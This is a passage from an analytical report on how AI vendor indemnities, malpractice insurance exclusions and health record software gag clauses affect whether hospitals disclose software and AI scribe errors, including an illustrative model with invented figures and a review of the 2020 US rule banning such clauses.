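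OpenAI asks for sole control of the defence and any settlement, though the customer may take part at its own expense. Anthropic controls the choice of lawyers and the strategy. But these powers apply only to claims covered by the provider's indemnity, which doesn't include patient injuries. If a hospital has to indemnify one of these providers against a patient's claim, the same clauses generally give the hospital control. A provider therefore can't use these clauses to take over a patient's lawsuit and keep the details quiet.

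None of the three providers' contracts forbids a customer to admit fault. Their terms on admissions protect the party that isn't running the defence. For example, OpenAI can settle without the customer's consent only if the settlement requires no admission of liability and doesn't impair the customer's rights. Anthropic lets the customer reject a settlement that would require the customer to admit wrongdoing, if the refusal is reasonable. These clauses don't stop a customer from publishing its own mistake.

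The duty to cooperate is vaguer. Suppose a publisher sues a hospital over text the model copied, and the hospital wants to publish a report on how often the model copies. The supplier's lawyers might ask the hospital to wait. If the hospital refused, the supplier could argue that it hadn't cooperated, and neither side could be sure how an arbitrator would rule. The risk of losing its indemnity could be enough to make the hospital delay the report, even if the supplier wouldn't win that argument.

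Exclusions based on what the customer knew are a more direct problem. OpenAI won't cover an output if the customer "knew or should have known" that it was infringing or likely to infringe, and Anthropic and AWS have similar exclusions. Google's wording, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, excludes outputs that the customer uses after the rightsholder notifies the customer of a claim. A written report of a problem is good evidence that the customer knew about it. A customer that investigates carefully and then keeps using the outputs could therefore lose cover.

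If suppliers extended their indemnities to patient injuries and kept this exclusion, a hospital that reported false drugs in its notes might have no cover for notes it signed the next day. This would give the hospital a good reason to stop using a dangerous tool, but it would also give managers a reason not to ask for an audit if they might not act on the results. The words "should have known" weaken that second reason, because a hospital that deliberately avoided finding out might still lose its cover.

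Microsoft instead makes copyright coverage conditional on testing. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a customer that builds its own product on the Azure OpenAI service to test the product for copied material, address significant problems, keep a report of the results and repairs, and give Microsoft the report if a claim arises. A supplier could use the same design for medical errors by covering patient claims only if the hospital regularly checked a sample of notes. To stay covered, the hospital would have to look for failures, and evidence that it had found some would support its claim for coverage.

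The reports still wouldn't reach other hospitals unless the contract required it. The conditions could also be so demanding that few hospitals would qualify for the indemnity, in which case it wouldn't change many hospitals' behaviour. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) expects few customers to meet the requirements for Microsoft's copyright protection.

### Liability insurance

The hospital's own insurance is more likely than an AI supplier to pay an injured patient. Its conditions can also restrict speech more than the providers' indemnities do. Under the standard general liability form that the Insurance Services Office publishes for US insurers, policyholders must notify the insurer as soon as practicable of events that may lead to a claim, and must cooperate with the defence. They bear the cost of any payment they voluntarily make or obligation they voluntarily assume without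 the insurer's consent. Some policies, especially in Britain, also forbid policyholders from admitting liability.

A factual warning that a scribe added drugs nobody had mentioned isn't an admission of liability, though a statement that the hospital failed to check the notes and harmed a patient comes much closer to one. Lawyers who can't supervise every sentence of a warning may prefer no warning at all.

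Many malpractice policies cover only claims that patients make during the policy period, but let the hospital preserve cover for later claims by reporting the circumstances that could lead to them. The hospital therefore has a good reason to tell its insurer about the false drugs before any patient complains. An insurer with many hospital customers might recognise a defect that no single hospital could see, but insurers generally have no duty to warn the other hospitals.

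New insurance exclusions for AI could make matters worse. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that US insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for professional liability and some other policies, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Malpractice cover is usually separate from general liability, so Verisk's exclusions may have little effect on injured patients, but an exclusion like Berkley's in a malpractice policy would affect them greatly.

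Such an exclusion gives the hospital a financial reason to blame a person. The insurer pays if a doctor typed the wrong drug, but may not if the AI scribe invented it. The two causes are often hard to tell apart, so the hospital could blame the doctor without lying, by ending its investigation once it found that a doctor had signed the note.

Vendors' insurance could be another source of money. ArentFox Schiff advises hospitals to require vendors to carry several types of cover and to name the hospital as an additional insured. This helps only if the vendor's policies don't exclude AI. The hospital may have to follow those policies' conditions on notice and cooperation as well as its own insurer's.

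### A worked example with invented figures

A simple model with invented figures can show how the conditions change the hospital's incentive. In the model, a patient claim costs $2 million. The probability of a claim is 5% if the hospital stays silent about the failure and 15% if it discloses the failure, because disclosure helps patients find out what happened.

The expected cost of a claim is its probability, times the share of claims the hospital has to pay, times $2 million. Without an indemnity, the hospital pays every claim, so its expected cost is $100,000 if it stays silent and $300,000 if it discloses, a difference of $200,000.

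| Cover for the patient's claim | Cost if silent | Cost if it discloses | Added cost of disclosure | Fine needed to offset it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No indemnity | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Indemnity that survives disclosure | $0 | $0 | $0 | None |
| Indemnity forfeited in 30% of disclosed cases | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Indemnity forfeited in all disclosed cases | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |
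| Indemnity forfeited only if the hospital stays silent | $100,000 | $0 | −$100,000 | None |

The last column assumes that a regulator detects 10% of the hospitals that stay silent. A silent hospital would pay the fine only one time in ten, so the fine has to be ten times the added cost of disclosure to offset it. If the regulator detected only 2%, the fine would have to be fifty times the added cost.

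An indemnity can discourage disclosure more than having no indemnity. With these figures, this happens once the hospital expects to lose its cover in more than two-thirds of disclosed cases. The indemnity removes the $100,000 expected cost of staying silent, so the hospital can have more to lose by disclosing. In the last row, the indemnity encourages disclosure because concealment voids the cover. Disclosing then saves the hospital $100,000, so no fine is necessary.

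For patient injuries, the providers' current contracts belong in the first row, because their indemnities don't apply. A copyright indemnity of any size wouldn't help a hospital worried about nifedipine. PointClickCare's clause could leave a customer worse off than in the first row. If the customer also had to pay $500,000 for the vendor's losses on each claim, disclosure would add $250,000.

The assumption that disclosure triples the chance of a claim is the most doubtful part of the example. Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied the University of Michigan's health system, which began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. The rate of new claims fell by about a third. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims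 across Michigan also declined during part of the period, so the programme may not account for the whole decline. A private conversation that includes an offer of money is very different from a public bulletin. But if disclosure reduced the probability of a claim from 5% to 4%, it would save even an uninsured hospital $20,000 on average.

The model also leaves out claims that a warning prevents. A hospital that announces the problem and searches its records might remove a false drug entry before any patient takes the drug. A hospital that fears lawsuits may therefore overestimate the cost of disclosure, but that estimate can still lead it to stay quiet if its lawyers believe it.

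### Other hospitals get most of the benefit

Suppose a warning would save 50 other hospitals $20,000 each, or $1 million in total, by helping them find the same defect. If disclosure costs the first hospital $90,000, the warning is worthwhile for hospitals as a group, but the first hospital receives none of the $1 million. Economists call this benefit to others a positive externality, and organisations that care mainly about their own costs will issue too few such warnings.

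Real hospitals also care about patients elsewhere, and their staff may have professional duties to report failures. These motives can outweigh a small financial loss but are less likely to outweigh a large one, so contract terms that increase the cost of disclosure still matter.

A generous indemnity also has a drawback. People take less care to prevent a loss when somebody else will pay for it, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the hospital could spend $60,000 a year on checking notes to reduce the chance of a $2 million claim from 5% to 1%. Without an indemnity, the checks would be worth buying because they would reduce the hospital's expected losses by $80,000, more than they cost. With a complete indemnity, they would save the hospital nothing. It might then find fewer failures, even though it would have less reason to hide those it found.

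The supplier, by contrast, has a stronger reason to improve the scribe and to learn about errors from customers once it has to pay for patient injuries. The total number of reports could rise or fall, depending on how much checking the hospital gives up and how much the supplier takes on. A testing requirement like Microsoft's would make the hospital less likely to stop checking, because it would risk losing its indemnity.

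### Why silence doesn't expose the worst products

According to one well-known economic argument, nobody needs to force companies to disclose bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers can infer it from a company's silence.

If three vendors sell AI scribes that make serious errors in 1%, 5% and 9% of notes, and none publishes its error rate, buyers expect the average, 5%, from each. The best vendor can do better by publishing its 1%. Buyers then expect the two silent vendors to average 7%, so the middle vendor publishes its 5%. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 9%. Economists call this process unravelling.

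The argument requires that sellers know their products' quality, that buyers know sellers have this knowledge, and that sellers can prove the quality at little or no cost. Buyers also have to notice who is silent and draw the right conclusion. The market for AI scribes meets these conditions poorly. The error rate that Fox and colleagues found depended heavily on the reviewer's standard, so a vendor's figure means little without an agreed test. Benchmark clauses make it harder for customers to check the figure and publish what they find. A vendor may also never have measured its error rate. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this possibility alone can stop the unravelling, because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no result to report.

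The argument fits hospitals even less well. They report on a product they bought, and few patients choose a hospital by its record of scribe errors. A hospital that reports nothing may have a good scribe, a poor checking process or a cautious lawyer. Other hospitals can't tell which, so they don't penalise it for keeping quiet.

Unravelling might work better in procurement. If a large buyer asked every vendor for results on the same test, a blank answer would look suspicious. Ontario's procurement tests show that a buyer can compare scribes this way. Smaller hospitals could benefit only if the buyer also published the results.

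### Mandatory disclosure and secret settlements

If voluntary disclosure doesn't work, an alternative is to require it. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied the effects of such a requirement in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, firms can spend money to learn how risky their products are, and consumers can use the information if the firms share it.

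A duty to disclose makes better use of what firms already know, but it can also lead them to learn less. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can pay for a test, publish a good result and hide a bad one. The test is less attractive if the firm has to publish the result either way. Polinsky and Shavell found that, for this reason, voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The same trade-off exists when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm their products cause whether or not they were careless, voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect.

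AI suppliers' contracts shift the cost of patient injuries towards hospitals, which puts suppliers closer to the cases where the trade-off exists. A duty to publish test results could lead some vendors to run fewer tests. Regulators could prevent this by also requiring the tests, though vendors might still choose easy ones. A duty to report failures that people have already noticed should discourage testing less, because a pharmacist who happens to notice a false drug hasn't paid for a test. The model doesn't cover this case well because its firms decide whether to buy information about their own products, while hospitals often discover faults in somebody else's by accident.

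Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum examined another source of secrecy, confidential settlements, in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005). In their two-period model, a firm develops a product of uncertain safety, and the people it harms may sue. If the firm settles confidentially, later buyers don't learn about the earlier injuries. The firm can then keep selling an unsafe product and has less reason to invest in a safer one.

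Products are less safe on average when a firm settles confidentially than when it commits to openness. Consumers understand this and may buy less from a firm that keeps settlements confidential. Openness costs the firm more in liability and research, but it avoids this loss of demand. A firm can therefore prefer openness if it has a cheap way to prove that it isn't hiding settlements, such as an audit.

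In AI supply, Daughety and Reinganum's model fits copyright claims better than patient claims. A provider that controls the defence of many customers' copyright cases could settle them one by one, and no single customer would see the pattern. In a patient's case, the hospital or its malpractice insurer usually negotiates the settlement, and a confidential agreement could hide the scribe's role from other hospitals and possibly from the vendor. The vendor may then lack the information it needs to repair the scribe. This problem doesn't arise in the model because the firm that settles also makes the product.

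The effect on demand may also be weaker than in the model, where buyers correctly expect secrecy to reduce safety. A hospital comparing scribes may not know which vendors' customers have settled claims, and dropping a scribe that is built into its record system could be expensive.

### Predictions that researchers could test

These theories predict the direction of each effect but not its size. Comparing hospitals with different contracts could be misleading, because a hospital that can afford good lawyers may also have a better safety team. Following the same hospitals before and after a contract or insurance renewal would be more informative, especially if researchers also counted how many notes each hospital checked.

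- When a hospital takes on an indemnity like PointClickCare's, it should share fewer of the failures it detects with outsiders. Public warnings should fall more than confidential reports, which are less likely to reach a patient's lawyer.
- When a malpractice insurer adds an AI exclusion, the hospital's incident records should blame staff more often and the AI tool less often, even if the errors themselves don't change.
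- If a supplier begins to cover patient injuries without requiring tests, hospitals should check fewer notes but disclose a larger share of the failures they find. With a testing requirement, the amount of checking should hold steady or rise.
- A rule that makes vendors publish all their test results should reduce voluntary testing. The reduction should be smaller among vendors that bear the full cost of patient injuries.
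- If a large buyer asks all vendors for results on one standard test, those with low error rates should answer first. Vendors that refuse should lose sales, unless buyers have another explanation for their silence.

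## Health record software contracts that restricted talk of defects

The closest precedent for AI contracts is the contracts for electronic health record software, which hospitals use to store notes, order drugs and tests, and look up results. For years, many of these contracts limited what a hospital could show outsiders and made the hospital pay when a fault in the software injured a patient. Doctors, lawyers and vendors had been arguing about gag clauses for more than a decade when the United States restricted them in 2020.

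### Why the comparison is close

*Death By 1,000 Clicks*, an investigation by KFF Health News and *Fortune* magazine, reported that the share of American hospitals with the software rose from 9% in 2008 to 96% about a decade later, after the federal government had put $36 billion into its adoption. More than 700 vendors sold such systems, but large hospitals mostly bought from a few, such as Epic and Cerner.

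Leaving a vendor was expensive. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), a report for the federal health department, explains that hospitals spent heavily to tailor the software and that often only the manufacturer could maintain it. A hospital could therefore keep paying a vendor that hadn't dealt with its safety complaints.

Some faults could affect every customer. Joseph Schneider, a paediatrician in Texas, told KFF Health News that parts of colleagues' notes kept disappearing. It took them weeks to find that the software deleted anything typed between curly brackets. The vendor had first blamed the doctors, and even its representatives didn't know about the fault. A short warning from another hospital could have saved them that time.

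Other faults depended on how a hospital set up the software. Two children's hospitals, in Pittsburgh and Seattle, installed the same system for ordering drugs and tests in intensive care. Deaths rose in Pittsburgh but not in Seattle, which had sent researchers to Pittsburgh to learn what had gone wrong. The software may not explain the whole difference, because Pittsburgh closed a nearby pharmacy at the same time. But the visit shows how much one hospital can gain from another's bad experience, and that some hospitals shared such experience while these contracts were common.

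Two differences between health record software and AI weaken the comparison. First, record software mostly follows fixed rules, so another hospital can often reproduce a fault, while an AI scribe may add a made-up drug to a note once and never repeat the error. Second, vendors owned the record system screens that showed a fault, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers own the outputs.

### Hold-harmless clauses and the learned intermediary

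Koppel and Kreda argued in *Health care information technology vendors' "hold harmless" clause* (*JAMA*, 2009) that vendors had almost no liability for harm from their software, even when clinicians had followed the instructions exactly.

The vendors relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. The vendors similarly argued that they don't practise medicine, so the clinicians who use their software should catch the mistakes. AI scribe contracts that make clinicians responsible for checking every note rest on much the same reasoning.

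Penn Medicine, where Koppel worked, summarised some of the article's examples. One trauma team noticed that its software had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm. Other software confused kilograms with pounds when working out doses, or wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A doctor might notice a dose about twice as large as usual. A missing allergy warning is much harder to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the doctrine is least convincing for such faults.

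*EHR Contracts* (2013) is a buyers' guide from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office in charge of health record policy. Marilyn Lamar, a lawyer who had negotiated for hospitals and doctors, wrote its main parts. Her example of a one-sided clause combines a hold-harmless promise with an indemnity. The customer must defend the vendor against any patient's claim arising from the software, "regardless of the cause", which would include a bug the vendor already knew about. Lamar also warned that the hospital's own insurance might not cover this promise.

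Such a promise could be expensive for a hospital. Fabian Ronisky, a patient, sued Epic after a California hospital's order for a virus test appeared on Epic's screen but never reached the laboratory. Epic denied that its software was defective and paid $1 million to settle in 2018. The hospital and two doctors paid $7.5 million. Under a clause like Lamar's example, a hospital could have to cover the vendor's share of such a settlement as well as its own.

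Experienced people disagreed about how common the clauses were. Lamar wrote that standard contracts "often" required customers to indemnify the vendor for patients' claims. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2010) attributed such terms to "some" vendors. Margalit Gur-Arie, a former health software executive, replied on The Health Care Blog that hold-harmless clauses were rare in the contracts Gur-Arie had seen, and that the usual term was a liability cap of six to twelve months' support fees. Gur-Arie also described the vendor's draft as a starting point for negotiation. Large hospitals may well have negotiated away the worst terms while small practices signed them.

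### The Institute of Medicine's thin evidence

Koppel and Kreda also complained that most contracts stopped hospitals from openly disclosing software problems, even to other customers with the same product. The Institute of Medicine's committee on the safety of health software, set up in 2010, took up the complaint.

The committee reviewed the research, met three times, held two public workshops and asked vendors about harm. The vendors' answers ranged from 0 to 40 adverse events a year, and no vendor supplied a full list. The committee had little ability to check what vendors or the public told it.

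The committee concluded that fear of breaking a nondisclosure clause could stop people from sharing safety information. It also concluded that hold-harmless clauses made this worse, because a hospital that believed it carried all the liability would be reluctant to publicise a fault. In the report's chapter on solutions, *A Shared Responsibility for Improving Health IT Safety*, the committee called bans on sharing information "the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency". It recommended that the health secretary do as much as possible to stop vendors from prohibiting the sharing of such information, including screenshots.

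That is a strong claim for the evidence the committee had. The committee acknowledged that there was "very little evidence" about how often vendors used these clauses or what effect they had. Its account of the clauses relied on Koppel and Kreda's article, a paper by an AMIA task force and private communications with three people, so its agreement with Koppel and Kreda is only partly independent.

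The same chapter also gives reasons to doubt that the clauses were the main cause of silence. Most adverse events in health care go unreported, including those involving paper records and those in hospitals that encourage reporting. Many customers also may not have known about the restrictions, because vendors put them in standard wording that small practices rarely had a lawyer read. The clauses couldn't have deterred customers who didn't know about them, unless those customers asked a lawyer for permission to publish and learned of them that way.

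The committee's best example is a study by Nanji and colleagues of 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions, almost 12% of which contained errors. The rate ranged from 5.1% to 37.5% depending on the prescribing system, but the researchers weren't allowed to say which system had which rate. A clinic reading the study could learn that one system's error rate was about seven times another's, but not which system to avoid. The committee doesn't say who imposed the restriction. A vendor's contract seems the most likely source, but a clinic or pharmacy that took part might have asked for anonymity.

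### Eleven contracts and a secret screenshot policy

In 2015 Darius Tahir, a reporter at Politico, used public records requests to obtain health record software contracts. MedCity News reports that Politico received 11 from health care organisations in three states, covering six vendors: Epic, Cerner, Siemens, Allscripts, eClinicalWorks and Meditech. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

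The contracts themselves were much better evidence than anything the Institute of Medicine had, because people could read the wording. Los Angeles County's contract with Cerner, for example, listed "displays and manuals" among the vendor's confidential information, alongside source code and prices. Under that wording, a picture of a confusing order screen would probably be confidential.

The sample was still small and not random. Public records laws mostly apply to public bodies, whose contracts may differ from those of private hospitals. Even if the 11 contracts had been chosen at random, the true share with such a clause could have been anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. Vendors told Politico they used the clauses rarely and only against breaches of intellectual property, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts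 EHR contracts*.

Politico's article was also not fully independent of the Institute of Medicine's earlier report, because one of its main critics of the clauses, David Classen, had helped write that report.

In June 2013 the vendors' trade association published a code of conduct whose signatories promised not to use contracts to stop customers "discussing patient safety issues in appropriate venues". Becker's Hospital Review's *17 Vendors Sign EHR Code of Conduct* lists five of the six vendors (Epic, Cerner, Siemens, Allscripts and Meditech) among the first companies to sign. Some of Politico's contracts may have predated the code. The code also let vendors keep "fair and reasonable" protection for their intellectual property, so a vendor could sign it and still treat its screens as confidential.

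According to Lamar's guide, a hospital bound by such a clause could generally report that the software might have harmed a patient, because that fact alone wasn't the vendor's confidential information. But it might need the vendor's consent to attach screenshots or pages from the manual, unless a law required the report. A breach could have severe consequences, including loss of the contract. Lamar also thought vendors were becoming more willing to allow safety reports. In 2016, ONC still warned buyers about gag clauses in a second guide, *EHR Contracts Untangled*.

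Sometimes even the rules on what a customer could publish were secret. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (Khairat, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) quotes the chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital in the Midwest. The hospital's vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication and had a document setting out the limits. "I'm not allowed to share the document describing the limitations," the officer said. This is one anonymous person's account, but the officer was in a good position to know.

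### Whether it matters that the clauses didn't ban criticism

Some people who knew the contracts well thought the phrase "gag clause" was misleading. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research*, a response to Politico, cites lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of health record contracts and had never seen a true ban on disparaging the product. According to this account, customers could complain in public and got into trouble only if they revealed confidential information or infringed the vendor's intellectual property. Gur-Arie hadn't seen an explicit ban on disclosing defects either, and suspected that talk of gag clauses came from clauses that stopped customers from using the product's name without permission.

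Classen, one of the critics, told Politico that insiders considered confidentiality and intellectual property clauses the biggest barriers to reporting adverse events. Both sides therefore describe roughly the same contracts, and disagree mainly about whether to call their restrictions a gag.

The difference between a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause matters more for some faults than for others. A hospital can explain the curly-bracket fault in one sentence, so a confidentiality clause would hardly weaken the warning, while a non-disparagement clause might block it altogether. A confidentiality clause that bars screenshots would weaken a warning about a badly designed screen much more. Raj Ratwani, who studies the safety of medical technology at MedStar Health, found that emergency doctors ordering Tylenol had to choose from a menu of 86 options, many of them irrelevant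 to the patient. A hospital can describe such a menu in words, but another hospital would need to see it to judge whether its own version has the same problem. Without a screenshot, it is also easier for the vendor to blame the user.

A hospital that doesn't know what its contract forbids may say less about defects than the contract allows. Michael Victoroff, a consultant at the malpractice insurer COPIC, said in Relias Media's *With or Without Gag Clauses, It Is a Hurdle for ED Defendants* that some users thought they weren't allowed to discuss defects even with their own insurers. He believed that they were probably wrong but that the fear still kept them quiet.

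The clauses didn't prevent all public criticism. Victoroff noted that people widely published general complaints without naming products. Ratwani's team posted videos of doctors struggling with record systems before the federal ban took effect. Well-connected researchers could evidently publish some of what the clauses seemed to forbid, perhaps because they had permission or vendors chose not to object.

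### Robert Wachter's screenshots

Robert Wachter, a prominent doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote about a young patient there who nearly died after a massive overdose of an antibiotic. The design of the hospital's Epic system was a large part of the cause, and Wachter wanted to print images of its screens to show readers how the mistake happened. He needed permission from Epic's chief executive, according to Dolbey, a company that sells software to hospitals, and Epic agreed.

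The case shows that a vendor could control important evidence about a near-fatal error. It doesn't show that Epic suppressed the story, because Wachter published it with the pictures. Dolbey also claims that Epic made customers sign non-disparagement agreements, which conflicts with what the lawyers cited by RealClearHealth had seen.

A famous doctor can probably get a chief executive's permission more easily than a hospital pharmacist can. In another case, Epic's chief executive refused to let a student print screenshots in a thesis, according to a column by the law firm Corboy & Demetrio (2016). Refusals like this are harder to find than approvals because they seldom lead to a publication, and people who expect a refusal may never ask.

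### How the eClinicalWorks faults came to light

Brendan Delaney, a health software specialist, started work for New York City in 2010, when the city was installing eClinicalWorks software in the Rikers Island jails. Delaney soon noticed serious problems. According to Delaney's later complaint, the software listed discontinued drugs as current and sometimes showed one patient's drugs beside another patient's note. Delaney also counted 1,884 tests whose results had never arrived.

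Delaney filed a whistleblower claim against eClinicalWorks in 2011. Separately, Owen Foster, a federal prosecutor in Vermont, was defending the government in a lawsuit over the death of Annette Monachelli, who had seen a doctor about severe headaches in late 2012 and died of a brain aneurysm two months later. The government alleged that the doctor had ordered a head scan through eClinicalWorks but that the software never sent the order. Foster began to look into the software, and Delaney's claim supplied some of the most damaging evidence. The federal investigation officially opened in 2015, and eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle it in 2017 while denying wrongdoing.

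The law itself probably accounts for some of the six years between Delaney's claim and the settlement, because whistleblower claims of this kind start under seal, so the court keeps them secret while the government investigates. Gag clauses may also have contributed. One of Politico's contracts came from eClinicalWorks, and Foster told KFF Health News that a "shield of silence" protected vendors.

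Foster also found plenty of information outside the whistleblower claim, including complaints to the Better Business Bureau, warnings on a message board for eClinicalWorks users and lawsuits around the country. Customers had been discussing the faults where a regulator was unlikely to look. The case is good evidence that scattered complaints can fail to warn the public, but it does little to show that a contract clause kept any particular customer quiet.

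### How many reports the clauses prevented

Nobody knows how many safety reports these clauses prevented. Several large vendors had them in their contracts, and according to testimony, some people felt bound by them. In 2019, a decade after Koppel and Kreda's article, there was still no official count of the clauses. WBUR (2019) reported that Andrew Gettinger, ONC's chief clinical officer, was asking the public whether many were in use.

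Quantros, a health care analytics firm, recorded 18,000 safety events involving health record software between 2007 and 2018, and one of its directors called the figure "drastically underreported". Hospitals therefore reported many problems through private channels while the contract clauses were in force, but the count doesn't show why others went unreported.

Silence about defects likely has several causes besides gag clauses. The American Medical Association's *3 EHR information-blocking tactics that can harm patients* points out that hospitals may avoid sharing safety information to stay on good terms with a vendor whose support they need. Hospitals also silence their own staff. Dean Sittig, who studies health software at the University of Texas, told Relias Media that a hospital wouldn't want a doctor saying its record system was unsafe, because patients might go elsewhere. Two doctors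 who described problems to KFF Health News asked it to withhold their names because their employers had forbidden them to talk.

A survey by Khairat and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the restriction came from vendors. They approached about 3,000 members of AMIA and used 126 replies. Of these respondents, 63% couldn't publish screenshots of their record system with test results, and only 21% could do so freely. Among users of commercial systems, fewer than 15% could publish without restrictions. But about half of the people whose hospitals used open-source or self-built software also faced restrictions, even though a hospital that builds its own system has no outside vendor to impose them.

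That second group had only 21 people, and people annoyed by restrictions may have been more likely to answer. The survey also asked about screenshots, not safety reports in general. Still, the results suggest that vendors' terms added to restrictions that many hospitals would have imposed anyway, and that banning the vendors' clauses would allow only some of the people who wanted to publish to do so.

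## What happened after the United States banned those restrictions

Since 2020 a federal rule has barred makers of certified health record software from using contracts to stop customers from discussing its faults. Hospitals can now tell safety bodies almost anything about the software, and tell everyone else most of what they see on their screens. It is less clear whether they say more as a result. A study of journal articles found no increase in screenshots after the ban, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. Many AI products probably fall outside the rule.

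### What the law protects

Section 4002 of the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted at the end of 2016, made federal certification of the software conditional on vendors letting customers discuss it freely. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so vendors that sell to hospitals effectively need it. ONC, the federal health record office, turned the condition into a detailed regulation, 45 CFR 170.403, in May 2020.

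The regulation (eCFR, *§ 170.403 Communications*) protects statements about six subjects: the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences with it, how people have used it, and developers' business practices on exchanging health data. Most reports of a fault fit at least one of these. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) counts alerts, error handling and clinical decision support as part of usability. Under the guide, the regulation also protects information about ways in which the software "did not function as was represented by the developer".

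The strongest protection depends on why somebody is speaking and to whom. A developer can't restrict any information on the six subjects, even its own confidential information and intellectual property, when a person or organisation is:

- making a disclosure that the law requires;
- telling a government agency, accreditation organisation or patient safety organisation about adverse events, hazards or other unsafe conditions;
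- telling a government agency about cybersecurity threats and incidents;
- telling a government agency about unlawful practices, including information blocking (obstructing access to health data);
- telling ONC, or a body that certifies software for it, that the developer has broken the certification rules.

The protection for hazard reports covers a case that OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not. A hospital that receives a confidential hazard notice from the maker of its certified record software can pass the notice to a regulator even when no law requires the hospital to do so.

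Warnings to other hospitals, journalists or the public get weaker protection. Developers may restrict these, but only on a few grounds.

| What the hospital wants to share | Hazard report to an agency, accreditor or patient safety organisation | Warning to another hospital or the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own description of a fault that users can see | Developer can't restrict it | Developer generally can't restrict it |
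| Screenshots | Developer can't restrict them | Developer may limit the number and forbid alterations other than annotation and resizing |
| Source code or background algorithms | Developer can't restrict them | Developer may forbid it |
| Knowledge gained only by testing the product before release | Developer can't restrict it | Developer may forbid it before release |

The number of screenshots a user may share depends on the fault. Showing a drug name cut short on the screen, ONC's example, may take only one image, while showing a fault in a process that runs across several screens may take images of all of them. Developers may limit video to problems that unfold over time, such as a delay in entering an order. They may also protect their intellectual property, but they may not forbid fair use, which is copying that US copyright law allows without permission. Under these rules, Robert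 Wachter would probably not have needed permission from Epic's chief executive to print the screens behind the antibiotic overdose, though Epic could have limited him to the images the story needed.

Confidentiality alone isn't a permitted ground for a restriction, so a hospital could probably pass on the parts of a vendor's fault notice that describe what users see. It might have to keep a technical explanation of the cause secret, because ONC's list of things users don't normally see includes software documentation and design specifications.

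### Old contracts and enforcement

From 30 June 2020, developers couldn't sign, renew or enforce a contract with a forbidden clause, but they could leave the clause in an existing contract until the next renewal or amendment. In the meantime, they had to write to customers every year, starting in 2021, to say that they wouldn't enforce it. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the agency also chose not to penalise violations until 5 April 2021. A hospital lawyer reading an old contract after that date could still have found a gag clause, which would have looked binding unless the lawyer knew about the notice or the rule.

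ONC enforces the rule through certification. Since April 2022, developers have had to attest twice a year that they comply, and software users can tell ONC about attempts to silence them. A developer that enforces a forbidden clause risks losing its certification, whether or not it sent the notices. The rule also covers pressure outside the contract, such as retaliation or intimidation over protected statements.

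ONC may be reluctant to revoke a vendor's certification because the penalty is so severe. Revoking a large vendor's certification would also hurt the hospitals that need certified software for Medicare programmes. A vendor that expects ONC to hesitate has less to fear, especially over a small violation such as refusing one researcher's request for a screenshot. Retaliation could also be hard to prove if the vendor took longer to answer a critic's support requests.

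Developers can still sue over false statements or infringement of their intellectual property, and ONC doesn't automatically treat an infringement suit as retaliation. A cautious hospital may therefore keep asking for permission it no longer needs.

The rule also applies only to developers, so a hospital that buys its record system can still forbid its staff to discuss it, as some did before the ban. But a hospital that has built and certified a system for its own use counts as a developer, so it can't silence the staff who use that system.

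### A search for screenshots in journal articles

In *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots* (2023), Bapna, Miller and Ratwani tested whether the ban had changed what researchers publish. They searched Medline, a database of biomedical literature, for American articles published between January 2015 and April 2023 on the usability and safety of health record software. Two of them independently read each article and noted whether it had a screenshot of a design or technical fault. If it didn't, they noted whether it described a fault in enough detail that a screenshot would have helped.

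| | 2015–2019 | January 2020–April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles retrieved | 151 | 70 |
| Relevant articles | 79 | 40 |
| Had a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Had none but would have benefited from one | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |

The share with screenshots hardly moved, and Bapna and colleagues concluded that the ban didn't appear to have affected it. But these are very small numbers. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

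√(0.076 × 0.924 / 79 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 40) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the change was −0.1 points, give or take about 10. This formula is rough when the counts are so low. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives an interval from about −9 to +13 points.

If the ban had doubled the share of articles with screenshots from 7.6% to 15.2%, the rise of 7.6 points would fall inside both intervals. A study of this size would detect such a doubling only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would require roughly 270 relevant articles from each period. The study can rule out a very large effect, though. If the ban had raised the share to a third, finding screenshots in only 3 of the 40 later articles would have been extremely unlikely.

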